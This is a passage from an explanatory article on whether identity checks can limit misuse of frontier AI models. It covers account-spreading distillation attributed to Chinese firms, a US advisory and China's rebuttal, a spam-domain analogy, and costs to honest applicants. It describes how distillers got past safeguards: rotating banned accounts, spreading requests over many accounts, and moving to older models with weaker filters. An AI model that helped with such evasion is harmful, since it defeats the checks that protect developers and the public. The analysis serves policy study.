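300,000 ÷ 5,380 ≈ 56 requests per account, or about 6 a day

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary user. Alibaba's accounts were far busier. At the peak, over 3,500 of them produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. For Alibaba to reach that volume at Moonshot's pace, it would have needed

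3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 accounts

If every account required a different person's document, Alibaba would have had to find half a million willing people or keep using each account so heavily that it stood out. At an illustrative price of $100 per borrowed identity, a large technology company could easily afford 3,500 identities ($350,000) but might hesitate to buy 500,000 ($50 million). An identity check could therefore be much more effective when the developer also monitors how heavily customers use each account.

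Identity checks would work only if Anthropic checked nearly everyone, including people who send six harmless requests a day. Even then, they wouldn't stop SenseTime from buying transcripts, because the original users could have been honest customers with valid passports.

Anthropic already links accounts without using identity documents, by looking for technical signs that many accounts belong to one organisation. It then tries to ban them together. When it banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic doesn't say whether Alibaba's total traffic fell in the meantime.

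### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on the subject, according to the NSA's notice of its release. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. They believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

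Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic shares some of its findings with the authorities, and the agencies may have relied on them, so the agencies' list is weaker confirmation than an independent one would be.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. At a separate briefing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation and said she had not read the specific reports, according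 to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objects to the secrecy, the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Neither ministry addressed the fake accounts in its reported remarks.

### Spammers and the .cn domain

AI companies have published no measurements of their identity checks, so the best evidence may come from another industry. Spammers need a steady supply of new web addresses because filters block the old ones. Until late 2009, many used addresses ending in .cn, China's national domain. That December, the Chinese registry began to require paper applications with a business licence and a copy of the applicant's identity document, and it stopped accepting applications from private individuals.

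*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu et al., 2011) combined past registration records with collections of spam and found that spammers registered far fewer new .cn addresses after the change. But spammers moved to other domains, especially Russia's .ru, which worked just as well for advertising fake pills.

The study has two advantages over anything published on AI accounts. Outsiders could look up who had registered a web address and when. The spam collections also didn't depend on the registry, so the new rules could not change how the researchers found misuse. But the study can't separate the effect of deterring people from the effect of excluding them, because the registry demanded documents and barred individuals at the same time.

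The comparison with AI holds quite well for the service that introduces the check. A serious document requirement can drive away misusers who have an easy alternative, even if some of them could have borrowed an identity. The comparison holds less well for what happens after misusers leave, because one web address is nearly as good as another, while a weaker model may be much less useful to someone who wants to break into a bank. AI companies could therefore prevent some harm even if everyone they turned away went elsewhere.

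Distillers are also harder to discourage than spammers. Spammers can use domains other than .cn, but a company that wants to copy Claude's reasoning needs Claude's answers and may have a large budget to get them.

Some distillers do switch, however. Before releasing a new model, Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. Fable's safeguards hindered these attempts, and Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees move to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards were filters, not identity checks, but a company that switches models to avoid a filter would probably also switch to avoid an identity check.

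### Who bears the cost

Even an accurate check can turn away many more honest applicants than misusers, because misusers are rare. If 10 of 10,000 applicants plan to misuse the model, a check that stops 80% of misusers and 5% of honest applicants would turn away 8 misusers and about 500 honest applicants.

| Invented figures | Misusers | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | 9,990 |
| Turned away | 8 | About 500 |
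| Approved | 2 | About 9,490 |

The check excludes about 60 honest people for every misuser it stops. That could still be worthwhile if one of the eight misusers it stops would have shut down a hospital. Outsiders would need to know how many people the companies reject, and how many of those later prove to have been eligible, to judge whether the check is worthwhile.

Independent security researchers are among the people these checks disadvantage most. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher levels, even if they have found serious flaws in widely used software. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and can show recent work or a client reference.

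An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation that are unrelated to its conduct, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

People without the right document have similar difficulties. Both companies reject digital identity cards, photocopies and expired documents, so a refugee with an expired passport may fail the check. In the OpenAI forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked the developer out before they could try their passport.

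Mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI admits that a technical fault wrongly removed some people's access to Daybreak Blue. It asked them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check had found them ineligible after more than a month of approved use. OpenAI's support staff can't override such decisions or explain the checks behind them. These are only anecdotes, and people who pass without trouble rarely post about it.

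Verification also creates sensitive records. TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data when Anthropic introduced its check. Anthropic uses Persona, which holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can consult them, for example during an appeal, and promises not to train its models on them or share them for marketing. It may still have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. This could deter a researcher who investigates a government's spyware from applying.

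Anthropic also usually requires members of its programme to let it keep their conversations so that it can look for misuse. A security team's conversations may describe flaws the team has not yet fixed, so the records would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control.

### Models that ask for no identity

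Anyone who fails a check, or doesn't want to take one, can use an open-weight model. When OpenAI launched its trusted-access programme, it predicted that many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders quickly. Wide availability would also limit what a passport check can achieve, because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the job.

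Illicit distillation could make this problem worse. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's answers to improve three generations of its Qwen models. It also warns that distillation can pass on dangerous skills without the safeguards that restrict them in the original model. If a company gets past an identity check once and its distilled model becomes available for download, people who would have failed the check could use some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in making this argument, and it doesn't estimate how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude.

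Investigators could use evidence from break-ins to study whether attackers switch to open-weight models when identity checks get stricter. They sometimes recover the attackers' tools, which can show which AI model was used. If the share of break-ins involving open-weight models rose after OpenAI or Anthropic tightened a check, while the total number of AI-assisted break-ins stayed the same, that would suggest the check had mostly moved attackers to other models. If the total fell relative to the number of break-ins that didn't involve AI, the check might have prevented some AI-assisted break-ins.
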